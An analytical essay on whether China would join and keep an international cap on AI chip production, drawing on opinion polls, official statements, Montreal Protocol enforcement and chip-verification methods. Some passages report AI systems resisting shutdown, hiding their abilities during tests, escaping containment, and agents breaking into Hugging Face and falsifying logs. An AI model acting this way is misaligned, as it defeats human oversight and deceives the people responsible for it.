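The conjecture had little support even in 2012. Bartneck and colleagues' *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude towards Robots* (2007) surveyed 467 people in seven countries about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho's *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009) tested the automatic associations of staff at an American and a Japanese university. Both groups linked people more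 readily with pleasant things and robots more readily with weapons. These samples were too small and unusual to represent whole countries, but they are better evidence than the hearsay about Japan that Branwen relied on.

Larger surveys have since found that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The 2019 World Risk Poll asked whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Nine per cent of Chinese respondents expected mostly harm, compared with 47 per cent of North Americans.

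A shared East Asian culture doesn't explain these results well, because Japanese answers are closer to American ones than to Chinese ones. When Ipsos put the same statement to people in 28 countries in late 2021, 78 per cent agreed in China, 42 per cent in Japan and 35 per cent in the United States. A 2023 report by the University of Queensland and KPMG found that 67 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 40 per cent of Americans and 23 per cent of Japanese. Indians were more trusting than the Chinese, so optimism may have more to do with living in a fast-growing economy than with culture. South Korea fits Branwen's conjecture better. In a Pew survey published in 2025, 16 per cent of South Koreans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 50 per cent of Americans.

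None of these questions is about the danger that most worries advocates of a chip limit, which is that superintelligence might kill everybody. Someone can think that might happen and still find a translation app useful. Chinese people who answer online polls are also more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

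Public opinion, even perfectly measured, would be a poor guide to what leaders believe. Americans are among the most worried people in these surveys, yet in September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Chinese leaders have restricted technology that people enjoyed, as in 2021, when they limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Still, because the Chinese public is optimistic about AI, the government faces little popular pressure to limit it, so any push for limits would have to come from the leaders themselves or their advisers.

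### What leaders might be afraid of

Chinese officials often say that AI must be "safe" and "controllable", which can refer to different dangers. The officials may mean misuse, such as people using AI for fraud, cyber attacks or weapons. McGuire thinks China and the United States share an interest in preventing, for example, a terrorist group from developing a biological weapon with AI. Governments can reduce this danger by testing models before release and restricting who may use the riskiest ones. A cap on chips would help only indirectly, by delaying more capable models.

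A one-party government may also worry that AI will weaken its hold on society by spreading forbidden ideas. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. But the Party can deal with forbidden ideas without American consent. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The Party might even want more Chinese chips so that people use systems it supervises.

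Loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody gave it and resists correction or shutdown, is a different danger. If such a system could do worldwide harm, one built in California would endanger China as much as one built in Hangzhou, so Beijing could not remove the danger by regulating Chinese companies alone. A government that fears this has a reason to want limits on everyone's AI, including its own.

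The word "controllable" is weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. In Chinese technology policy, it often means free from dependence on foreign suppliers, which China would achieve by making more chips. A statement is better evidence if it mentions human control or describes AI acting on its own.

### The official record

Chinese officials have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects such statements, includes his remarks. That November, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. In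 January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition among countries would bring a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

The most authoritative statement is Xi's July 2026 address in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). He said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

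These remarks take up a small part of the speech. Xi also called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", urged countries to share open-source technology, and said China wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop with speed and stability. Ding had made a similar point at the World Economic Forum, saying a driver needs reliable brakes before he can accelerate with confidence. Both men treat safety as a way to let China develop AI quickly. A leader who expected to lose control of AI soon would probably be more wary of open-source models, because developers cannot recall a model once other people have copied it.

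China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, TC260, gave a more detailed account of the danger on 14 September 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In the passages that MIRI quotes, TC260 described a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that includes "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, and said this trend might develop faster than people can foresee and control. The committee listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. It also cited industry reports of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities during tests and breaking out of the environments meant to contain them.

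The framework is in some ways better evidence than the speeches. TC260 writes largely for Chinese developers and regulators, so it has less reason than a diplomat to say things for show, and it mentions behaviour that only people who follow the research closely would know about. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and TC260 said self-improving AI "demands attention and vigilance", which is a reason to watch the technology and perhaps to slow it later.

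Some prominent Chinese scientists go further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He also signed an open letter that year asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

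China's leaders evidently respect these scientists, and Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. But a government can let worried scientists represent it abroad without sharing their worries. It also hears other advice. Senior executives of Chinese AI companies have generally not asked for a slowdown on safety grounds, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mint.

Zeng's claim that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe gives a government that acknowledges the danger a reason to accept limits. But if laws, monitoring and emergency plans are enough, as Xi's speech implies, a government can take the danger seriously and still make as many chips as it can. None of the Chinese leaders in MIRI's collection says such measures might fail.

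### What the statements say about chips

None of the passages MIRI quotes mentions chips, and Xi proposes no cap on chips, computing power or model training in his speech. Chinese officials tend to ask for more chips when they discuss them.

MIRI quotes Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI. In the same speech, Li complained of an insufficient supply of AI chips, according to the Reuters report that MIRI cites. The plan China published that day (full text in Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) calls AI "an international public good" and asks countries to build data centres and computing capacity faster, which is close to the opposite of a production limit. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international institution for AI, but it also opposes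 "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

Xi was less direct in 2026. Just after calling for emergency response systems, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American restrictions. MIRI quotes his call for emergency response systems but omits this complaint.

Zhang's "stop button" is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's later alarm about remote switches in Nvidia's chips, unless China shared control of the button.

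Chinese leaders' silence about a production limit is only weak evidence that they would refuse one. A government whose chip industry is so far behind would be foolish to open negotiations by offering to cap its own output. It would wait for the United States to make a proposal, which the United States has not done. But Chinese leaders' statements about the danger don't show that they support a limit either.

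### Two readings of the record

MIRI sees the statements as signs of a willingness to coordinate that goes back to "at least 2017". Its source for that year is China's national AI plan, which also set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. MIRI wants a treaty and, as the memo's title suggests, selected encouraging statements. The memo is therefore useful for finding the most cooperative things Chinese officials have said, but not for judging how often they say them.

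McGuire suspects that Beijing wants safety talks mainly to gain technology. He argues that the risk of falling further behind the United States shapes Chinese policy much more than the risk of dangerous models in the wrong hands. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI includes this agreement among its promising signals, but McGuire says that, while sensible, it is not a template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI.

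The two readings could both be right, because MIRI's evidence is about what Chinese officials acknowledge and McGuire's argument is about what they would give up. A leader could sincerely fear losing control of AI but fear American dominance more. He could also raise export controls in safety talks because he cares about both.

Evidence that China would make sacrifices for safety could settle the dispute. For example, its government might delay a powerful model or let foreigners examine one before release. The statements MIRI collected contain no such offer. They are evidence against Branwen's claim that China has little fear of the technology, at least as a description of what its government says, but they don't refute his further claim that China has no motive to make concrete, near-term sacrifices.

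### Whether China rejected calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Mint reported two days later that China had criticised these calls, and Vesti.bg wrote that the foreign ministry had rejected them. If these reports are right, China's response is the most direct evidence so far that its leaders do not think the danger justifies limits.

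The ministry's own words are less clear. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development, but his quoted reply does not mention the pace of AI.

In the Chinese text, which 曹 and 吴 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Guo warns against spreading "threat narratives", which is less dismissive than the English translation, "fear-mongering". Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the reporter had asked about both Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security and the calls to slow down. Guo may therefore have been objecting to talk of a threat from China rather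 than a threat from AI, although Xinhua's headline writers took him to mean AI.

When asked about the American calls again a day later, Guo said AI's "incredible speed" made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and he pointed to TC260's new framework. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)).

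So Guo had two opportunities to support a slowdown and did not, though he did not reject one either. Amodei had made support difficult. As Vesti.bg notes, he combined his proposal with strict controls on chip exports and wanted the United States to keep a strong lead over China. The state-run Global Times called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Even a Chinese government that was terrified of AI would have objected to those terms, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries and relaxed the controls.

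### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and the foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it (South China Morning Post (2026)). When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards for AI, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and its next meeting would be held by November. The White House also announced a channel through which the governments could tell each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would be reported or what kind of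 notification would be given.

Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, getting into computers in either country without permission. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

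An incident channel might change what Chinese leaders believe about the danger, though it would not itself limit anything. Regular reports of small accidents might have some of the effect that McGuire expects from an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, without the catastrophe. The reports would be more convincing if they came from the country whose companies had caused the accidents, but Washington would have to be willing to describe American failures to its main rival. After the September summit, McGuire told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. He also thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

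Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not promise any limits on what either country could build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

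CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* observed that the Chinese account did not mention AI chips. Washington had tightened its rules on them three days earlier, so if Beijing wanted safety talks only as a way to get technology, this would have been an obvious time to link the two in public. The omission counts slightly against McGuire's reading. But Xi may have raised chips in private, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to the new rules. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thought Beijing was courting Trump because it needed to stop further export controls.

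Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This was the most specific result of the meeting, and it would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it, so neither government has defined a "major" operation or said how much a human must decide. Bessent also said the agreement was unrelated to the competition over AI, in which he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

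On the same day, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit in Shenzhen he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An arrangement between two governments might not count as globalist regulation, and a chip agreement that began with China and the United States could perhaps count as guardrails.

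Trump talked about chips at the same briefing, but only about which ones to sell. He wanted China to get "older chips" and said that China would make its own if it couldn't buy any. Neither government has said that the guardrails would cover chip production. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

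## Whether an agreement would be kept after signature

If Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails" ever came to cover chip production, each government would have to judge whether the other would keep its word. An agreement can break down in several ways, and a remedy for one may not address another, though sceptics in Washington often treat Chinese cheating as a single risk.

### Kinds of non-compliance

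A government can itself order violations of an agreement it has signed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a vast secret weapons programme, which Western governments understood only after a defector described it in 1989. The closest case for China is a September 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its companies. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, an official at the US National Security Agency, said China was breaking the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation. The dispute was not resolved, because the agreement had no inspectors and no accepted way of establishing who was behind an attack.

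Firms can also break the rules without any order from the central government, while local officials ignore the violations. Local leaders have reason to do so because they have growth targets to meet. More inspectors might reduce these violations, but a stricter treaty would not help much.

A state can also follow the wording of an agreement while defeating its purpose. In the early 1990s China promised to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States accused it of supplying Pakistan with the M-11, whose advertised range was 280 kilometres. American officials pointed out that the M-11 would fly farther with a lighter warhead, and in 1994 China agreed to count that longer range. Nvidia similarly designed chips just below the limits of the 2022 US export controls.

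Finally, a state can leave openly, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. China has not withdrawn from any major arms control treaty. But in 2017 its foreign ministry said the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong was a historical document that no longer had any practical meaning, which had much the same effect as leaving.

The best evidence on how China keeps a production limit comes from the Montreal Protocol, which it joined in 1991.

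### How scientists traced the CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol phased out CFC-11, a gas manufacturers used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and developing countries had to stop making it by 2010. Old refrigerators and foam panels still leak it, but if nobody makes more, the amount in the air should fall at a fairly predictable rate.

In May 2018, American and European scientists reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half since 2013. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The additional emissions probably came from East Asia, according to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024).

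Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed this down with measurements from two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When wind carries polluted air to a station, the concentration of the gas temporarily rises above its background level. The scientists used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, and worked out which emissions, from which places, would produce the readings. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

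This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in neighbouring countries. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the rise, because monitoring stations cover only part of the world. According to UNEP, the Protocol's member states were still evaluating sites and costs for new stations in 2025.

Air samples can show roughly where a gas comes from, but not who made it or why. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, learned more by talking to Chinese foam makers. Its *Blowing It* (2018) reported that eighteen companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, and that executives described this as common practice. UPI (2018) reported that factory owners knew the gas was illegal but found it cheap and effective, and that several said inspectors rarely came. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reported that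 one firm said local officers warned it of inspections.

The Protocol itself may have encouraged the violations. According to EIA, as Yang reports, China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began to phase out the main legal substitute for CFC-11 in 2013. Substitutes became more expensive, and small foam makers went back to the banned gas. A limit on chips would also raise prices, which would increase the reward for breaking the limit.

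### How Beijing responded

Chinese officials denied the problem and acted against it at the same time. At a meeting of the Protocol's members in July 2018, the Chinese delegation condemned EIA's "baseless accusations" and its methods of collecting evidence. That month, the environment ministry demolished two illegal CFC-11 plants, in Liaoning and Henan. Between August and October, the ministry inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in the products of ten. In November, China's delegates admitted to the other members that the country's system for monitoring these gases was "extremely weak".

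The denials resumed in May 2019, after Rigby and colleagues published their findings. A centre at the environment ministry said large-scale use of CFC-11 was "impossible" (Hou, 2019, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). The centre relied on calculations by the foam industry's association, which showed that the amount of legal foaming agent its members consumed from 2011 to 2017 matched the amount of foam they made. These calculations did not account for the CFC-11 that scientists were measuring in the air. In the same month, officials destroyed another illegal plant in Henan.

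UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives China's own account of its enforcement. The ministry inspected another 656 companies that summer and found suspect samples at 37. It also monitored the production of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 companies in China produced carbon tetrachloride, all as a by-product. From June 2019 supervisors worked at all 16 in two-week shifts, and the ministry required permanent monitoring equipment there. Producers of another refrigerant offered informants rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

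Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. In 2019 they were about 5,000 tonnes, some 10,000 tonnes less than the yearly average for 2014–2017 and slightly less than before the rise. It is less clear how much of this fall the government caused. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production fell during 2017 and 2018, perhaps partly before anyone outside China had raised the alarm. The round-the-clock supervision of raw materials came too late to explain most of the fall.

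Officials also caught very little of the CFC-11. They seized about 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018, and about 43 more at the plants they destroyed in 2018 and 2019. By one estimate, the amount stored in eastern China's foam and equipment grew by up to 112,000 tonnes over the same years. One factory owner in Zhejiang bought and used 849.5 tonnes in three years, China Daily reported. In China's first criminal case of this kind, a court sentenced him to ten months in prison and fined him 50,000 yuan.

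Nothing in this record suggests that Beijing ordered the violations. It had little to gain from cheaper foam and much to lose, since Japan warned at the July 2018 meeting that it might struggle to keep paying into the Protocol's fund at the same level. Most likely the central government did not know how much CFC-11 its firms were using, was embarrassed to learn it from foreigners, and cared enough about its reputation to stop them. The New York Times (2021) similarly concluded that Beijing had cracked down while denying there had ever been a serious problem. But Beijing had left its monitoring so weak that it missed thousands of tonnes a year for about five years.

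### The HFC-23 that should have disappeared

Emissions of another gas, HFC-23, raise more doubt about official reports. The gas is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Producers can destroy it before it escapes, and China and India reported that their plants were doing so. If their figures were right, world emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017.

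In 2020 Kieran Stanley, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, and his co-authors reported that emissions had instead reached a record in 2018. They could not say definitively where the gas came from but pointed to China as a likely source, according to Inside Climate News (2021). Either the plants had not destroyed as much as they claimed, or somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

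If the HFC-23 did come from China, the government accepted false or mistaken reports from companies it could easily have checked. HCFC-22 comes from a fairly small number of large, registered plants, so the ministry can't blame thousands of hard-to-find workshops, as it could with foam. Ten HCFC-22 producers had set up the hotline for reporting illegal production of other gases. But the episode doesn't show that Beijing knew the reports were wrong, and China didn't violate a treaty, because it accepted the Kigali Amendment and its rules on HFC-23 only in 2021.

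China's reforms after the CFC-11 affair were slow. In 2019 it told the other member states that it would finish revising its regulation on these gases in 2020, but the version now in force, the State Council's *Regulations on Administration of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2023), dates from 29 December 2023. Yang notes that scientists detected rising levels of HFC-23 and the pesticide methyl bromide in 2023 and 2024, which again raised suspicions of illegal emissions in China.

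### From gases to chips

Local tolerance would be a smaller problem at chip fabs than it was at foam factories. China has few advanced fabs, and the state owns large stakes in them and follows their progress closely. SMIC could hardly make a large number of unreported AI chips without somebody in Beijing knowing. If inspectors discovered such production, Beijing could not blame a few rogue businessmen, and other governments would reasonably conclude that Beijing had approved it.

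Chip owners and users are more like the foam makers. Registering every cluster above the MIRI draft's threshold would involve universities, start-ups, cloud companies and local governments that have invested in data centres. Many would want more computing power than the rules allowed, and some would be on good terms with local officials. A production limit that did not cover existing chips would avoid much of this trouble.

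Beijing's motives would also differ under a chip agreement. Chinese leaders had no interest in cheap foam, so they gave up little when they closed the illegal plants. Extra AI chips would help them make China more self-sufficient and improve its position relative to other countries. The CFC-11 case shows that the central government can enforce a limit when it wants to, but that is less reassuring if the government itself is tempted to cheat.

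Chip production can't be measured from abroad the way CFC-11 emissions can. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect CFC-11 without Beijing's permission, and no Chinese official could interfere with their instruments. For chips, other member states would rely on satellite images, intelligence, company records and whatever access China granted. Even with atmospheric measurements, about five years passed between the start of the new CFC-11 emissions and their discovery. Five years of undetected chip production could decide the competition that the agreement was meant to restrain.

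### What inspectors could establish

A fab's existence is the easiest thing to establish. As Branwen noted, its size and its use of power and water make it hard to hide, and it depends on a few specialised suppliers for years before it makes anything useful. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret fab for the best AI chips today, and expect this to hold for the coming years. Their argument is brief, but it fits what is known about the industry. They add that this could change if developers find ways to build dangerous systems with less compute, because simpler fabs might then be enough.

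So a government that wanted to exceed the limit would probably have to do it at a fab everyone knew about, and inspectors would need to find out how many chips that fab made. On visits, they could see whether the production lines were running and how many silicon wafers passed through them. It would be harder to work out the number of usable chips, because that depends on the share that work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI processors. It should ship 180,000 processors a month if 30 per cent of them work, and 240,000 if 40 per cent do. Engineers are always trying to raise this share, so an inspector who knew only the number of wafers could easily be wrong by a third. Inspectors could remove most of the doubt by counting chips after testing, but they would have to be in the building more or less permanently.

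Supply records provide a second estimate. If each processor in this example needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, then 180,000 processors need 1.08 million stacks, and the memory makers' deliveries should roughly match that number. Packaging plants can provide another count. Checking these suppliers resembles the Chinese ministry's decision to monitor carbon tetrachloride at 16 plants instead of looking for CFC-11 in thousands of foam factories. Checking one set of figures against another works only if they come from people with different interests. The foam association's figures also balanced, but they all came from the industry that was breaking the rules.

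Existing chips are harder to count than new ones. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centres they had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, nearly as many as Epoch AI attributes to all of China. They do not suggest that these chips are all Chinese or that anyone is hiding them, and an agreement would require the owners to declare them. But each government would start out very unsure how many chips the other had, and a limit on production would not reduce that uncertainty.

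Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Technology could make these checks less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose location could be confirmed by timing their signals to servers around the world, so inspectors would not have to visit them. But the chips would need better protection against tampering than they have now, and most of the methods in the survey need years of further research. Scher and Thiergart are still fairly hopeful, because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. An agreement in the next few years would therefore depend on manual counts by inspectors, the kind of checking that makes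 Beijing most suspicious.

### China's own toolmakers

For now, foreign companies could supply much of the independent evidence. ASML knows how many lithography machines it has sold to each Chinese fab, and its engineers help maintain them. Each machine can print only so many wafers an hour, so anyone with a list of a fab's machines can calculate its maximum output without relying on its managers' reports. The Korean and American memory makers could provide a similar check on the number of AI processors.

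This evidence will lose value as Chinese fabs replace foreign equipment. Naura and AMEC, two Chinese toolmakers, already sell machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. Lithography machines have been harder to copy, though Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet made a working chip. If a Chinese fab used Chinese machines and Chinese memory, its records and its suppliers' records would all come from companies that answer to the same government, so the records could match even if they were wrong.

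Inspectors could respond by extending their checks to the toolmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips if fabs become easier to build. This seems feasible, since the machines are large and few companies make them. But China would have to let inspectors into the companies its self-sufficiency depends on, and foreign rivals would be eager to learn how far those companies have progressed.

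US export controls make the problem worse by giving China more reason to build its own machines. The pressure might help bring about an agreement, as McGuire hopes, but the longer the controls last, the less foreign suppliers will be able to say about whether Beijing is keeping it.

### Whether China could check the United States

Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to worry about cheating as American officials would, since even slight American cheating could produce more chips than China's entire output. The supplier records that help the United States would be of little use to China, because ASML, TSMC and the memory makers are based in places that cooperate with the American government.

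China could probably track commercial chips in the United States better than Americans can track Chinese ones. Nvidia reports its sales to shareholders every quarter, American companies announce their big data centres, and journalists and research groups such as Epoch AI publish counts of the chips. China also has its own satellites. It would know much less about chips used by American military and intelligence agencies.

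American law might also be an obstacle. The 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse any inspection he judged a threat to national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. A Congress that considers China the country's main adversary would presumably want similar exceptions for fabs and data centres, and China would then demand the same.

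The two governments could station inspectors at each other's plants, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left the plants and mostly stayed away from the production lines, which limited what they could learn. Chip inspectors would need closer access because they would have to count many small parts instead of a few large missiles.

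Inspectors would also need to work in Taiwan, since those in Arizona or Texas could not check the chips that TSMC makes there. Taipei would be very unlikely to admit officials sent by Beijing, so China would have to rely on inspectors from an international agency to tell it whether the United States was keeping the agreement.

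## How the reasons may change over decades

A government that won't rely on foreign inspectors today may think differently in fifteen years. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen thought many of his five reasons would weaken before 2040. For example, he expected nationalism and xenophobia to decline as China's population aged, and respect for international law to grow as China came to benefit from "a tidy status quo". He offered no evidence for either prediction, but 2026 is halfway between his essay and 2040, so his forecast can now be partly checked.

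| Reason | Around 2012 | Late 2026 | Has it weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth comes first | Growth target of 7.5 per cent | Target of 4.5 to 5 per cent; security and self-sufficiency rank beside growth | Yes, but self-sufficiency is now an obstacle too |
| Chip interests | No national chip fund | 687 billion yuan raised for the Big Fund; several chip executives in prison | No, the industry has more to protect |
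| Distrust of rules and inspection | Wary, but a member of many treaties | Rejected the South China Sea award; fears back doors in American chips | No |
| A claim to develop as the West did | No absolute climate target; sought special treatment in trade | Has promised an absolute cut; seeks no new special treatment | Yes |
| Little fear of AI | Hardly any official comment | Xi warns of loss of control | Yes, in what officials say |
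| Relative position (not on Branwen's list) | Free to buy most foreign chips and tools | US export controls and open rivalry | No, it has grown much stronger |

Three of the five reasons have weakened, so the forecast that "many" would weaken was fair. But ageing played no part in this, and only the trade concession looks like China protecting a status quo that suits it. The reason missing from the forecast has probably strengthened by more than the others have weakened.

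### Age and generation

China's median age was about 35 when Branwen wrote and is about 40 now, and the United Nations expects it to reach the high forties by 2040. Aging may not make the country less nationalist, because the best-known study found that older people are more nationalist than younger people.

Alastair Iain Johnston published *Is Chinese Nationalism Rising?* in the winter of 2016–17. According to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*, he had worked with Peking University researchers since 1998 on a recurring survey of Beijing residents. From 2002, respondents rated how far they agreed that they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, that China is better than most countries, and that "everyone should support their government even when it is wrong".

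Johnston compared people born after 1978 with people born earlier. The younger group was still at school when the government began its patriotic education campaign in the early 1990s. In every survey, they were much less likely than the older group to agree strongly with each of the three statements. By 2015, older people were more than twice as likely as younger ones to agree strongly that people should support a government even when it is wrong.

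These results could mean that people grow more nationalist as they get older. In that case an ageing China would become more nationalist, the opposite of what Branwen expected. The results could instead mean that people keep the outlook they formed when young. Nationalism would then fall as the older generation died, as Branwen expected, but ageing would not be the cause.

Nationalism in China could rise or fall by 2040, depending on whether younger people keep their outlook as they age. As a rough illustration, suppose that in 2015, 20 per cent of adults born after 1978 and 40 per cent of older adults were strongly nationalist. The younger group made up about two-fifths of adults that year, so the national figure would have been 32 per cent. By 2040 the same group will make up about two-thirds of adults. If they keep their outlook, the national figure will fall to 27 per cent. If people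 instead adopt their elders' outlook when they turn 37, it will rise to 35 per cent, because only a quarter of adults will be younger than that.

Johnston's data slightly favour the generational explanation, because the gap persisted for 13 years while the oldest members of the younger group moved from their early twenties to their mid-thirties. But new young adults kept joining that group, and 13 years is too short to be conclusive. His working paper *The correlates of nationalism in Beijing public opinion, 1998-2002* (Johnston, 2016) found less nationalism among residents with more education, higher incomes and experience of foreign travel. If these factors reduce nationalism, it could decline for reasons unrelated to age.

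Events moved opinion far more than either effect in the calculation. About half of young Beijing residents strongly preferred Chinese citizenship to any other in 2007, and more than 70 per cent did in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics. By 2015 barely a quarter strongly agreed with such statements. A negotiator would therefore learn more from the previous two years' events than from China's age structure.

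Jessica Chen Weiss of Cornell University found that younger Chinese people were more hawkish than older ones, and that internet users and the elite were more hawkish still. Kelley (2019), in *How hawkish is the Chinese public?*, reports that Weiss used five surveys from 1998 to 2016, including the same Beijing survey, a poll of 5,445 internet users and interviews with 358 members of the elite. Most respondents wanted China to spend more on defence and rely more on military strength, and were willing to send troops to reclaim disputed islands.

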